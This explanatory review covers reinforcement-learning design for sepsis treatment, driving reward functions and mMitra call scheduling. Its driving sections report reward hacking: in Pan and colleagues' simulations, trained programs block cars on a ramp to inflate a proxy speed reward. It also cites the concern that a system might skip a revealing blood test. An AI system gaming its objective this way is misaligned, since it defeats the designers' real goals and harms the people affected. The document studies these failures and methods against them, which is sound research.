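Confounding can also make treatment look more effective than it is. When doctors judge a case hopeless, they may stop the vasopressors, and the patient soon dies. In the records, stopping the drug then appears to cause the death. To reduce this problem, the AI Clinician's designers excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. They had to infer the doctors' intention from the pattern of doses, so the rule will miss some cases. The AI Clinician's recommendation of more vasopressors therefore shows only that any bias against treatment did not dominate, not that its states were free of confounding.

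### Doses that doctors rarely tried

The records are least informative about unusual treatments, which are the ones that might lead to a better policy. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes a concern that Jeter and colleagues raised about severely ill patients. The usual treatments have consistently low values because many of these patients die regardless of treatment, but a rare treatment may have a high value because the few patients who received it happened to live.

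Suppose every treatment in some state gives a 60% chance of survival, and doctors have tried ten of them five times each. Any one of these ten has about an 8% chance that all five patients lived, so the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 55%. If one does, a planner that picks the treatment with the highest value will choose it over a common treatment whose 60% survival rate comes from hundreds of patients.

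The designers limited the system to actions that doctors took fairly often, and ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. A state of average size has at most about 330 observations, so in the other 237 states, where doctors had chosen the action less often, the advice may rest on 16 cases or fewer. A stricter limit would make the estimates more reliable, but keep the advice closer to what doctors already do.

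Liu and colleagues handle the uncertainty more openly. They estimate a range for the value of each dose, reject only doses that are clearly worse than the best one, and mark doses that never occur in the records. The doctor then sees several acceptable options instead of one.

### Survival or organ scores as the reward

The AI Clinician's rewards depended only on whether the patient survived, so it had 13,666 outcomes from which to learn the value of up to 246,000 decisions. Nothing in a single stay shows whether the fluids at hour 8 or the vasopressor at hour 40 determined the outcome. Jeter and colleagues argue that rewards based only on survival kept the system from learning the basic relationship between the two treatments and blood pressure. They wanted intermediate rewards for short-term results such as normal blood pressure.

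Komorowski and colleagues give medical reasons for rewarding survival. Randomized trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes led to worse long-term survival. Extra fluid, for example, can improve blood pressure and urine output within hours but harm the organs later. They write that experienced doctors often remind junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. A reward based on survival can favor a treatment that worsens these measurements in the short term but prevents a later death.

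*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system, by Raghu and colleagues (2017), that learned from its intermediate rewards to recommend less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. The rewards used the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and penalized both high scores and increases in the score. In the records, the sickest patients had high scores and received aggressive treatment, so that treatment always came with large penalties. The records contained no similar patients who had gone without it, so the system could not learn that they would have done worse.

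Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk of death, then rewarded the system for every four-hour fall in that risk as well as for the final outcome. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per step, and the share of doctors' decisions that the system rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. The records can't show whether the system agreed more with doctors because it learned short-term effects it had missed or only because it adopted the doctors' short-term goals.

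Riachi and colleagues suggest using the predicted risk in potential-based hints, like those for the simulated bicycle, to give frequent feedback without changing the goal. They note that earlier sepsis systems had not done this. It would not help with confounding, because the predicted effect of each treatment would still come from the same records.

The choice of reward also limits which actions a designer can safely add. Riachi and colleagues point out that a system that is rewarded for good test results and also chooses which tests to order might avoid the blood test that would reveal a worsening infection.

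### What clinicians did with the advice

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records from the same hospital and built it into a program called the AI Clinician Explorer. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from the records. Each clinician treated one patient without advice, one with a short text recommendation, one with an added explanation of how the system had classified the patient, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers chose cases in which the system disagreed with what most doctors had done.

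Clinicians chose the same treatment as the system about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference is about two decisions. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but they did not follow it more often.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the vasopressor and rejecting the fluids, or by agreeing with both but giving the fluids first and waiting to see the effect.

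Many of the clinicians' objections were to how the states and actions were designed. One recommendation was for 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The figure came from dividing the recorded doses, many of which were small, into equal groups. Clinicians also did not want to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they could check the response after one. Eleven said they would do bedside tests whose results the model did not have, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart helped, or using ultrasound.

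The same group later tested whether doctors can make use of advice that is often poor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, without fixed clusters. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar moments in past records, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the fewest deaths. With 12 possible treatments, each has about eight of these moments on average. On past records, the model scored better than doctors overall, but its scores were significantly lower in two kinds of complex case, where they were no better than the doctors'.

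In a randomized experiment, 228 American critical care doctors chose treatments for written descriptions of complex cases. Five experts had rated every option beforehand, without seeing the model's advice.

| Advice | Doctors who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
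| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often moved to a neighbouring option, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan. None of the three forms of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice, so the experiment does not show that the model helps. A score for the advice alone was also a poor guide to what happened when doctors used it. Advice on which options to avoid had the best expected result of the three, but the doctors who saw it chose a top-rated treatment least often. The doctors had time to think, however, and no patient's life depended on their answers.

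### When to start one drug

More recent work has addressed narrower questions. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Its system decides only when to add a second, vasopressin.

| | AI Clinician | Vasopressin study |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | 4 hours | 1 hour |
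| Actions at each step | 25 | 2 (start or wait) |
| Possible plans | About 10²⁵ over 72 hours | 121 over 120 hours |
| Reward | Survival or death | Death in hospital, blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose |

There are far fewer plans because the only choice is in which of 120 hours to start vasopressin, if at all. Many more patients in the records therefore followed each plan. But the system gives no advice on fluids, the dose of vasopressin or when to stop it.

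The researchers developed the rule with 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas 31% actually received it. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

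This evidence is stronger than the 2018 study's because it comes from three separate sets of records and the researchers tested for confounding in several ways. In one test, they looked for an effect on whether deaths fell in odd or even hours, which treatment could not influence, and found none. But they calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it changed both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. Their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either might have an effect that large.

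The result also depended on the designers' choices. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, which means no effect. None of these settings is a medical fact, and a doctor who reads only the main result can't tell how much it depends on them.

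Randomized trials are less encouraging. *ABC'S of AI* (2026) cites a pooled estimate that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the risk of death by about 5%, with a range from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase, and advises caution because the new study's benefit is larger than expected. Timing might explain the difference. Vasopressin did not improve overall survival in VASST, a trial with 778 patients, but *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* (2026) reports that 28-day mortality in the less severe cases was 26.5% with it and 35.7% without. However, VANISH also found no reduction in overall mortality, even though doctors in that trial started vasopressin earlier than the rule usually would, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 (*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, 2026).

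The team plans to try its model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock*. Others have studied similarly narrow questions, such as when to give steroids in sepsis, also using past records (*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, 2026).

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomized trial, in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, that is testing when to start vasopressin, without any AI. Each hospital alternates between two strategies, one that recommends vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 and one that waits until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the strategy in use when a patient arrives is random, it doesn't depend on how sick the patient is, as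 treatment did in the old records. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support the rule's general preference for starting early. It will not show whether the rule picks the right moment for each patient, because both strategies use only the dose of other vasopressors, while the rule also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began.

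## Automated driving: what published reward functions imply

The AI Clinician's reward depended on a single outcome, survival. A reward function for a self-driving car has to combine many outcomes, including progress, collisions, compliance with traffic law, fuel use and passengers' comfort. The weights on these outcomes determine how much progress makes up for a collision, and a designer can choose the weights without calculating that amount.

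In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues worked out what published reward functions for driving imply. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They chose ten for close study and reconstructed the reward functions, mostly by writing to the researchers.

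They developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four in this table has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning that it may have one.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 papers included hints, and none of the eight studied closely discussed whether they were safe |
| Does it rank two drives differently from people? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
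| Does it allow more risk than people do? | 9 of 9 did |
| Do trained cars exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases |
| Is a desired outcome missing? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | 9 of 10 |

The hints included rewards for overtaking and for steering straight, and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Potential-based hints would not have changed the best policy. One team noticed that its racing program stayed in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

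### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the scores of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and only two of those gave the parked car the higher score. One of the other seven was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

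In Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's (2019) reward function for driving through a roundabout, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second. It loses 10 points for a collision, about as many as it earns in 0.2 seconds of driving. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful drive scores 1,225 points, a crash halfway through scores 601.5, and staying parked scores −50.

A crash ends the drive and forfeits more than 600 points, so a car trained on this reward will avoid crashing if it can. The problem arises when the car can't drive safely and the alternative is not to drive at all. People face the same choice when they decide whether to go out in an ice storm.

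### The test of risk

The third check is to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre, −100 per crash and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes every 500 km on average earns 500 points between crashes and loses 100, so driving is better. The two choices are equal at one crash every 100 km, and driving scores better whenever crashes are further apart than that, even though a 100-point penalty may look severe next to 1 point per kilometre.

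Knox and colleagues use a more general method from utility theory. They look for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip. If each trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, there are on average p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, the average distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

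On a 10-kilometre trip in the example, arriving scores 10 and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. This gives p = 95/105, or 9.5 successful trips per crash. The successful trips cover 95 km and the crashed one covers 5 km, for a total of 100 km again. The second check, however, depends on the length of the trip. On a 250-kilometre trip, crashing halfway scores 125 − 100 = 25, which is more than the parked car scores.

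One of the two reward functions that passed the second check was for turning at an intersection (Isele and colleagues, 2018). It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful turn scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Driving therefore scores better on average than waiting if the car completes more than about five turns per crash. The other function, from the LeTS-Drive system, requires about 25 successful 40-metre trips per crash.

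| | Distance per collision |
|---|---|
| Intersection reward, break-even point | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive reward, break-even point | 1.02 km |
| Drunk US drivers aged 16–17, estimate | About 2,000 km |
| Sober US drivers aged 16–17, estimate | About 75,000 km |

Under the other seven reward functions, driving beats staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk teenagers crash 37 times as often as sober ones, and that the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The human figures in the table follow from these two ratios. The crash rates come from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), in which drivers aged 16–17 had the highest rate of any age group. Knox and colleagues chose these groups because American law forbids drunk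 driving but lets 16-year-olds drive, so the level of risk that society tolerates probably lies between the two.

The comparison is rough because the human rates include only crashes reported to the police. Many minor crashes go unreported, but they are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The exact break-even distances are less reliable. For the crash in LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a score of −515.71, which would give a break-even distance of 0.2 km, but their figure of 1.02 km matches the score of about −2,342 that the reward formula gives. They also assume that a parked car keeps losing points for 120 seconds. If a car lost no points by declining the trip, staying parked would beat a perfect drive, because a successful trip scores −31, so the reward function was evidently not designed for deciding whether a car should set off.

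### Why designers choose small penalties

A program crashes constantly at the start of training, and if the penalty for each crash is too large, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Small penalties help avoid this. If the program earns 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of 75,000 points would make driving score better than staying parked only if it averaged more than 75,000 km between crashes. An untrained program that crashed every kilometre would lose a net 74,999 points per kilometre, so its best option would be to stay parked.

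Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its intended weight as the program improves. This answers the objection in principle, but they did not test it by training a car.

Even with the right weights, a designer also has to choose what to measure. If the reward for progress is the share of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second.

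Knox and colleagues propose, among other things, expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths, and in 2020 it valued preventing one at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel were worth a dollar and nothing else mattered, the break-even point would be one death per 11.6 million km. Pricing outcomes this way would make that figure explicit, though people could still object to it.

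### Research papers and cars on the road

These findings are about research papers, not deployed cars. Most of the programs drove in simulators, and a company's car may use a different reward function or none at all. The break-even distances also do not measure how often the trained programs crashed. The researchers usually judged their programs by other measures, such as the share of trips completed, and adjusted the rewards until the driving looked satisfactory.

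In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) survey about 100 papers that all use the same simulator, CARLA. They list the move from simulation to real roads among the unsolved problems.

Checking rewards has received less attention. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no comprehensive method for validating rewards except the eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand. Searching for loopholes by hand is hard because nobody can list everything a car might do. But comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and designers could do it before training.

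### Stronger programs, worse traffic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs on faulty rewards, which the audit did not do, to find out whether such rewards do more harm as programs become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored each program on a "true" reward that was not used to train it.

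Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell | True reward fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a busy highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving. The program controls the acceleration of the automated cars, and receives the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. The true reward favours short commutes and smooth driving. The proxy reward uses average speed in place of commute time.

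Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp, so the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered them, never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

A hypothetical example shows why average speed and average commute time can favor different behavior. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 100 km/h and one is stopped on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 90 km/h. If it stays put, the average speed is 2,000/21 = 95.2 km/h, so rewarding average speed favors staying put. Over 10 km, merging gives every car a commute of 6.7 minutes. If the car on the ramp waits for an hour first, the average commute is 8.9 minutes. A stopped car counts as a single zero in the average speed however long it waits, but every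 minute of waiting lengthens the average commute.

The small networks behaved better only because they had not found the policy that scored best. A designer who tested this reward on a small network would have seen cars merging normally and might have concluded the reward was sound. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final program longer than the ones they used to tune the reward, which creates a similar risk.

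Pan and colleagues also varied how finely the program could control acceleration, by rounding its choices to larger or smaller steps. With finer steps, the proxy score stayed about the same but the true reward fell. The action space can therefore affect how much harm a faulty reward does, although Nashed and colleagues considered it the less controversial part of the design.

Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid. When the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the pandemic task, more testing for infection gave the program better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

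The count of five failures depends on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used more insulin, which cost more overall, so Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure, though a doctor might call it a success. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage of restricting people before they could see a reason. The traffic case is clearer, since hardly anyone would want a road system that leaves people on the ramp.

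Sudden drops are hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing scores 50%.

### Correlated proxies

Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive as they normally do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this idea to define reward hacking more precisely. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function R̃ is a correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for R̃ does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

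J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

J is the average reward that a policy earns, with later rewards discounted.

The first condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If a designer rewarded long commutes by mistake, the result would be bad but would not count as reward hacking. The second condition sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy doesn't count either. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was "unhackable" only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no practical proxy is.

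The correlation between average speed and short commutes depends on whose driving the researchers measure. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation under human-like driving. Pan and colleagues had found a negative one in the merging task, in the driving of their own trained programs. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so human driving provides almost no evidence about how good a proxy average speed is in that situation.

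Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize policies for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Their method maximizes

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when a rare situation becomes common. Suppose cars are stuck on the ramp in 0.1% of situations under human driving. A policy that raises this to 1% has a χ² of about 0.08, while one that raises it to 10% has a χ² of about 9.8. In theory, λ should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. If r is 0.5, the penalties are about 0.25 and 2.7 standard deviations, so blocking the ramp often would have to raise the proxy a great deal to be worthwhile.

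These are the true rewards in three of the tasks, and higher (less negative) is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. For the insulin task, the true reward here is the patient's health and the proxy emphasizes cost, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
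| Trained on the proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks and produced better policies than the base policy. In traffic and insulin dosing, the results were close to those from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the policy improved little on the base policy, probably because the best policy is very different from it. The method also needs a base policy that is already acceptable, which human driving provides but a new task may not.

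The results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward would not need the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and try to avoid the problem. They look for the policy whose lowest score is highest across all reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy. By this criterion, a policy that always scores at least 2 is better than one that scores 10 under some of these reward functions and −50 under others.

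This method achieved a higher worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its policies remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of which situations the base policy rarely reaches. The earlier software estimated this poorly, so its policies still entered some of those situations.

The designer still has to supply r. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. In another version, the designer lists the features that might matter, such as speed and acceleration, and the program considers different weights on them. The designer can see from the resulting worst-case weights which parts of the reward are most open to exploitation. This version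 can guard against wrong weights on the listed features, but it lost some of its advantage when the researchers tested it on rewards with features missing from the list.

### How the reward affects attention

The reward can also influence which parts of the state a program uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compares three driving programs that have the same network design and training data but different rewards. The basic reward subtracts 1 point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The second reward adds 0.2 for each step of progress and subtracts 0.2 for leaving the route. The third adds terms for comfort, speeding and time to collision, with a penalty that grows as the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

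The researchers measured attention, the share of weight that the network gives to each of its 280 inputs. The ten inputs that describe the planned route received 7.1% of the attention under the basic reward, 33.5% under the second and 16.4% under the third. The three programs had similar accuracy, between 96.7% and 97.4%, so comparing accuracy alone would have revealed little of this difference.

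The third program's attention to other road users was also higher, at 5.6% compared with 4.2% for the second. In 16 of 26 scenarios, it was higher even when no collision was near. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute this to the time-to-collision penalty, which they believe teaches constant vigilance. But the third reward also added two other terms, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. The difference was absent or reversed in the other ten scenarios, and the researchers observed the basic program in only three. High attention to an input also doesn't prove that the input determined what the car did.

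Checking attention could still help designers notice when a program largely ignores something they consider important, but it would not show whether the reward's weights are sensible. Under the second reward, five steps of progress, or half a second of driving, offset the penalty for a collision. A car that makes steady progress for four seconds and then crashes scores 8 − 1 = 7 points, while a parked car scores 0. Because it ranks the crash above staying parked, this reward fails the same check as seven of the nine rewards in the audit.

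### Ranking objectives

When a reward is a weighted sum of objectives, enough progress can always make up for a collision. To prevent this, some designers keep moral limits on a driving policy outside the reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the objectives separate and ranks them, with safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

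The program predicts a range of possible future rewards for each action under each objective. It starts with safety and removes any action that is clearly worse than another. It then compares the remaining actions on risk, and then on each of the other objectives in order. The program can therefore use progress to choose between two actions that are about equally safe, but not to bring back an action it has removed as unsafe.

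Under a strict ranking, the car would never cross an intersection if stopping were even slightly safer. The value estimates are also noisy, so a tiny difference may mean nothing. The designers therefore have the program treat two actions as equal if their scores differ by less than a set tolerance.

They tested the program in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights that it had not seen in training. These are the results in the densest traffic:

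| Method | Successful trips | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, with a larger network | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Ranked objectives, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Ranked objectives, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% |

With the smaller tolerance, ranking clearly helped, although the car still collided on more than a third of its trips. With the larger tolerance, ranking did slightly worse than the larger network with a weighted sum, which contradicts the paper's claim that the ranked method consistently did better.

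The tolerance thus takes over part of the weights' role, because it determines how large a loss of safety the program ignores when it compares actions on progress. Abouelazm and colleagues scale the tolerance to the spread of the program's own estimates, so a tolerance of 0.2 does not correspond to any fixed number of kilometres per crash. A regulator would still need a test like Knox and colleagues' to find out how much risk a given tolerance allows.

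## Health calls to mothers in India: two states per person

Most of the driving programs ran only in simulators. A much simpler model, which tracks one yes-or-no fact about each person, has been used to choose which women in India get a phone call from a health worker. Researchers have tested it in randomized trials with thousands of mothers.

The Indian charity ARMMAN runs mMitra, which sends pregnant women and new mothers recorded voice messages about their health and their baby's. The messages, each a minute or two long, continue until a year after the birth. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the project by its designers, reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening and to sort out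 problems, but they can make only a few hundred calls a week.

ARMMAN and its research partners, including Google, first tried to predict which women would stop listening to the calls. Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used the call records of more than 300,000 women to do this in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. But the list of women at high risk can be much longer than the staff can call in a week, and the women most likely to drop out are not always the ones a call would help.

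### One fact about each mother

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes the model that replaced these predictions. Each mother has her own MDP, with a step of one week. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, about half the average message length, and "not engaging" otherwise. The two actions are to call her or not. The reward is 1 for each mother who is engaging and 0 for each who is not. The number of calls each week can't exceed a fixed limit, K.

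A mother who misses one week after five months of listening is therefore in the same state as one who has heard nothing for five months. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) reports that in Kilkari, a larger Indian program, people's listening depended on their earlier record, which violates the Markov property. The state also tracks listening on a phone that may belong to the mother's husband or family.

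Even with only two states per mother, the combined problem is enormous. The weekly limit links the decisions about different mothers, because a call to one uses time that could have gone to another. A planner that solved the whole problem at once would need a separate state for every combination of engaging and non-engaging mothers. For 1,000 mothers, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹. If the staff can make 30 calls a week, there are also about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose whom to call each week.

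### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Researchers call this kind of problem a restless bandit. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler chooses which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play, and each machine stays as it is until the gambler plays it. This bandit is "restless" because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls them. No one knows an efficient way to find the exact best policy.

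The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. Suppose the charity earned a bonus of λ points for every week it left a particular mother alone. With no bonus, a call is worth making if it helps at all. As the bonus rises, calling and not calling eventually become equally good. The bonus at that point is the Whittle index of the mother's present state:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call)

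Here Q_λ is the action value when the bonus is λ. The index measures how much a call to this mother is worth, including its later effects. Each week, the system calls the K mothers with the highest indices.

In an invented example, three mothers are not currently listening. The discount factor is 0.9, and a call has no effect on a mother who is already listening.

| | Asha | Bina | Chitra |
|---|---|---|---|
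| Chance of listening next week without a call | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call | 70% | 30% | 7% |
| Chance of continuing, once she is listening | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Whittle index | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

A call raises Bina's chance of listening next week by 0.2. If she listens then, she is 80 percentage points more likely to listen the week after than if she had not, and part of this advantage carries over to each later week. With later weeks discounted, listening next week is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57 weeks of listening, so her index is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3.57 = 0.64. A call raises Asha's chance by 0.3, but listening one week makes her only 10 percentage points more likely to listen the next. Listening next week is therefore worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1) = 1.10 weeks for her, and her index is 0.30. If there is time for only one call, it goes to Bina, although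 calling Asha would add more to next week's expected listening.

Mate and colleagues simulated groups that mixed mothers who return on their own with mothers who may leave for good. A rule that looked only one week ahead could do worse than calling at random, while the index did well throughout. In their real trial, 48% of the mothers, like Bina and Chitra, had less than a 20% chance of returning in a given week without a call.

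The shortcut turns one problem with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states into 1,000 problems with two states each. The resulting policy is approximate, but under certain technical conditions it gets closer to the best policy as the number of people grows. The shortcut also assumes that mothers don't influence one another, which may be wrong for sisters or neighbours.

### Mothers with little history

A lack of data limits the model, although a computer could easily handle ten states per mother once the problem is split up. With two states, the designers need four probabilities for each mother: her chance of listening next week from each state, with and without a call. With ten states, they would need 180. A mother may stop listening within weeks of enrolling, and the records contain few calls to any one person.

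Mate and colleagues therefore pooled the records of 4,238 earlier mothers. They used k-means, the algorithm that the AI Clinician's designers used on patients, to sort the mothers into 40 clusters by how often each one started and stopped listening when nobody called. They then trained a second program to predict a mother's cluster from what health workers record at enrolment, such as her age, education, income, stage of pregnancy and who owns the phone. A new mother gets the probabilities of her predicted cluster from the start. With 40 clusters and two states, there are only 80 index values to compute, so a charity with little computing power can look them up each week.

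The average error of these clusters was 0.027, compared with 0.228 for clusters based on enrolment facts alone. Much of this advantage is probably built in, because the method groups mothers by the same probabilities that the error measures. The estimated effect of a call is less certain, because some clusters lacked the necessary records of calls and the designers filled the gaps with a rule of thumb.

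### The field trials

The first trial began in April 2021 and ran for seven weeks. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. The first group got no extra calls. In the second, health workers called mothers in order of enrolment, a simple rule that charities often use. In the third, they called the mothers the bandit model selected. The second and third groups each got about 225 calls a week, enough to reach 20% of the mothers in each group over the trial.

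The researchers measured engagement drops by comparing the number of mothers listening each week with the number at the start, then adding up the losses. The group without extra calls had a total of 1,944 drops.

| | Calls in order of enrolment | Calls chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drops prevented, compared with no extra calls | 101 | 622 |
| Reduction in drops | 5.2% | 32.0% |
| p-value, compared with no extra calls | 0.740 | 0.044 |

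Each call the model chose prevented about 0.4 drops, compared with about 0.06 for each call made in order of enrolment. The p-value for this comparison was 0.098, so the evidence that the model did better is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

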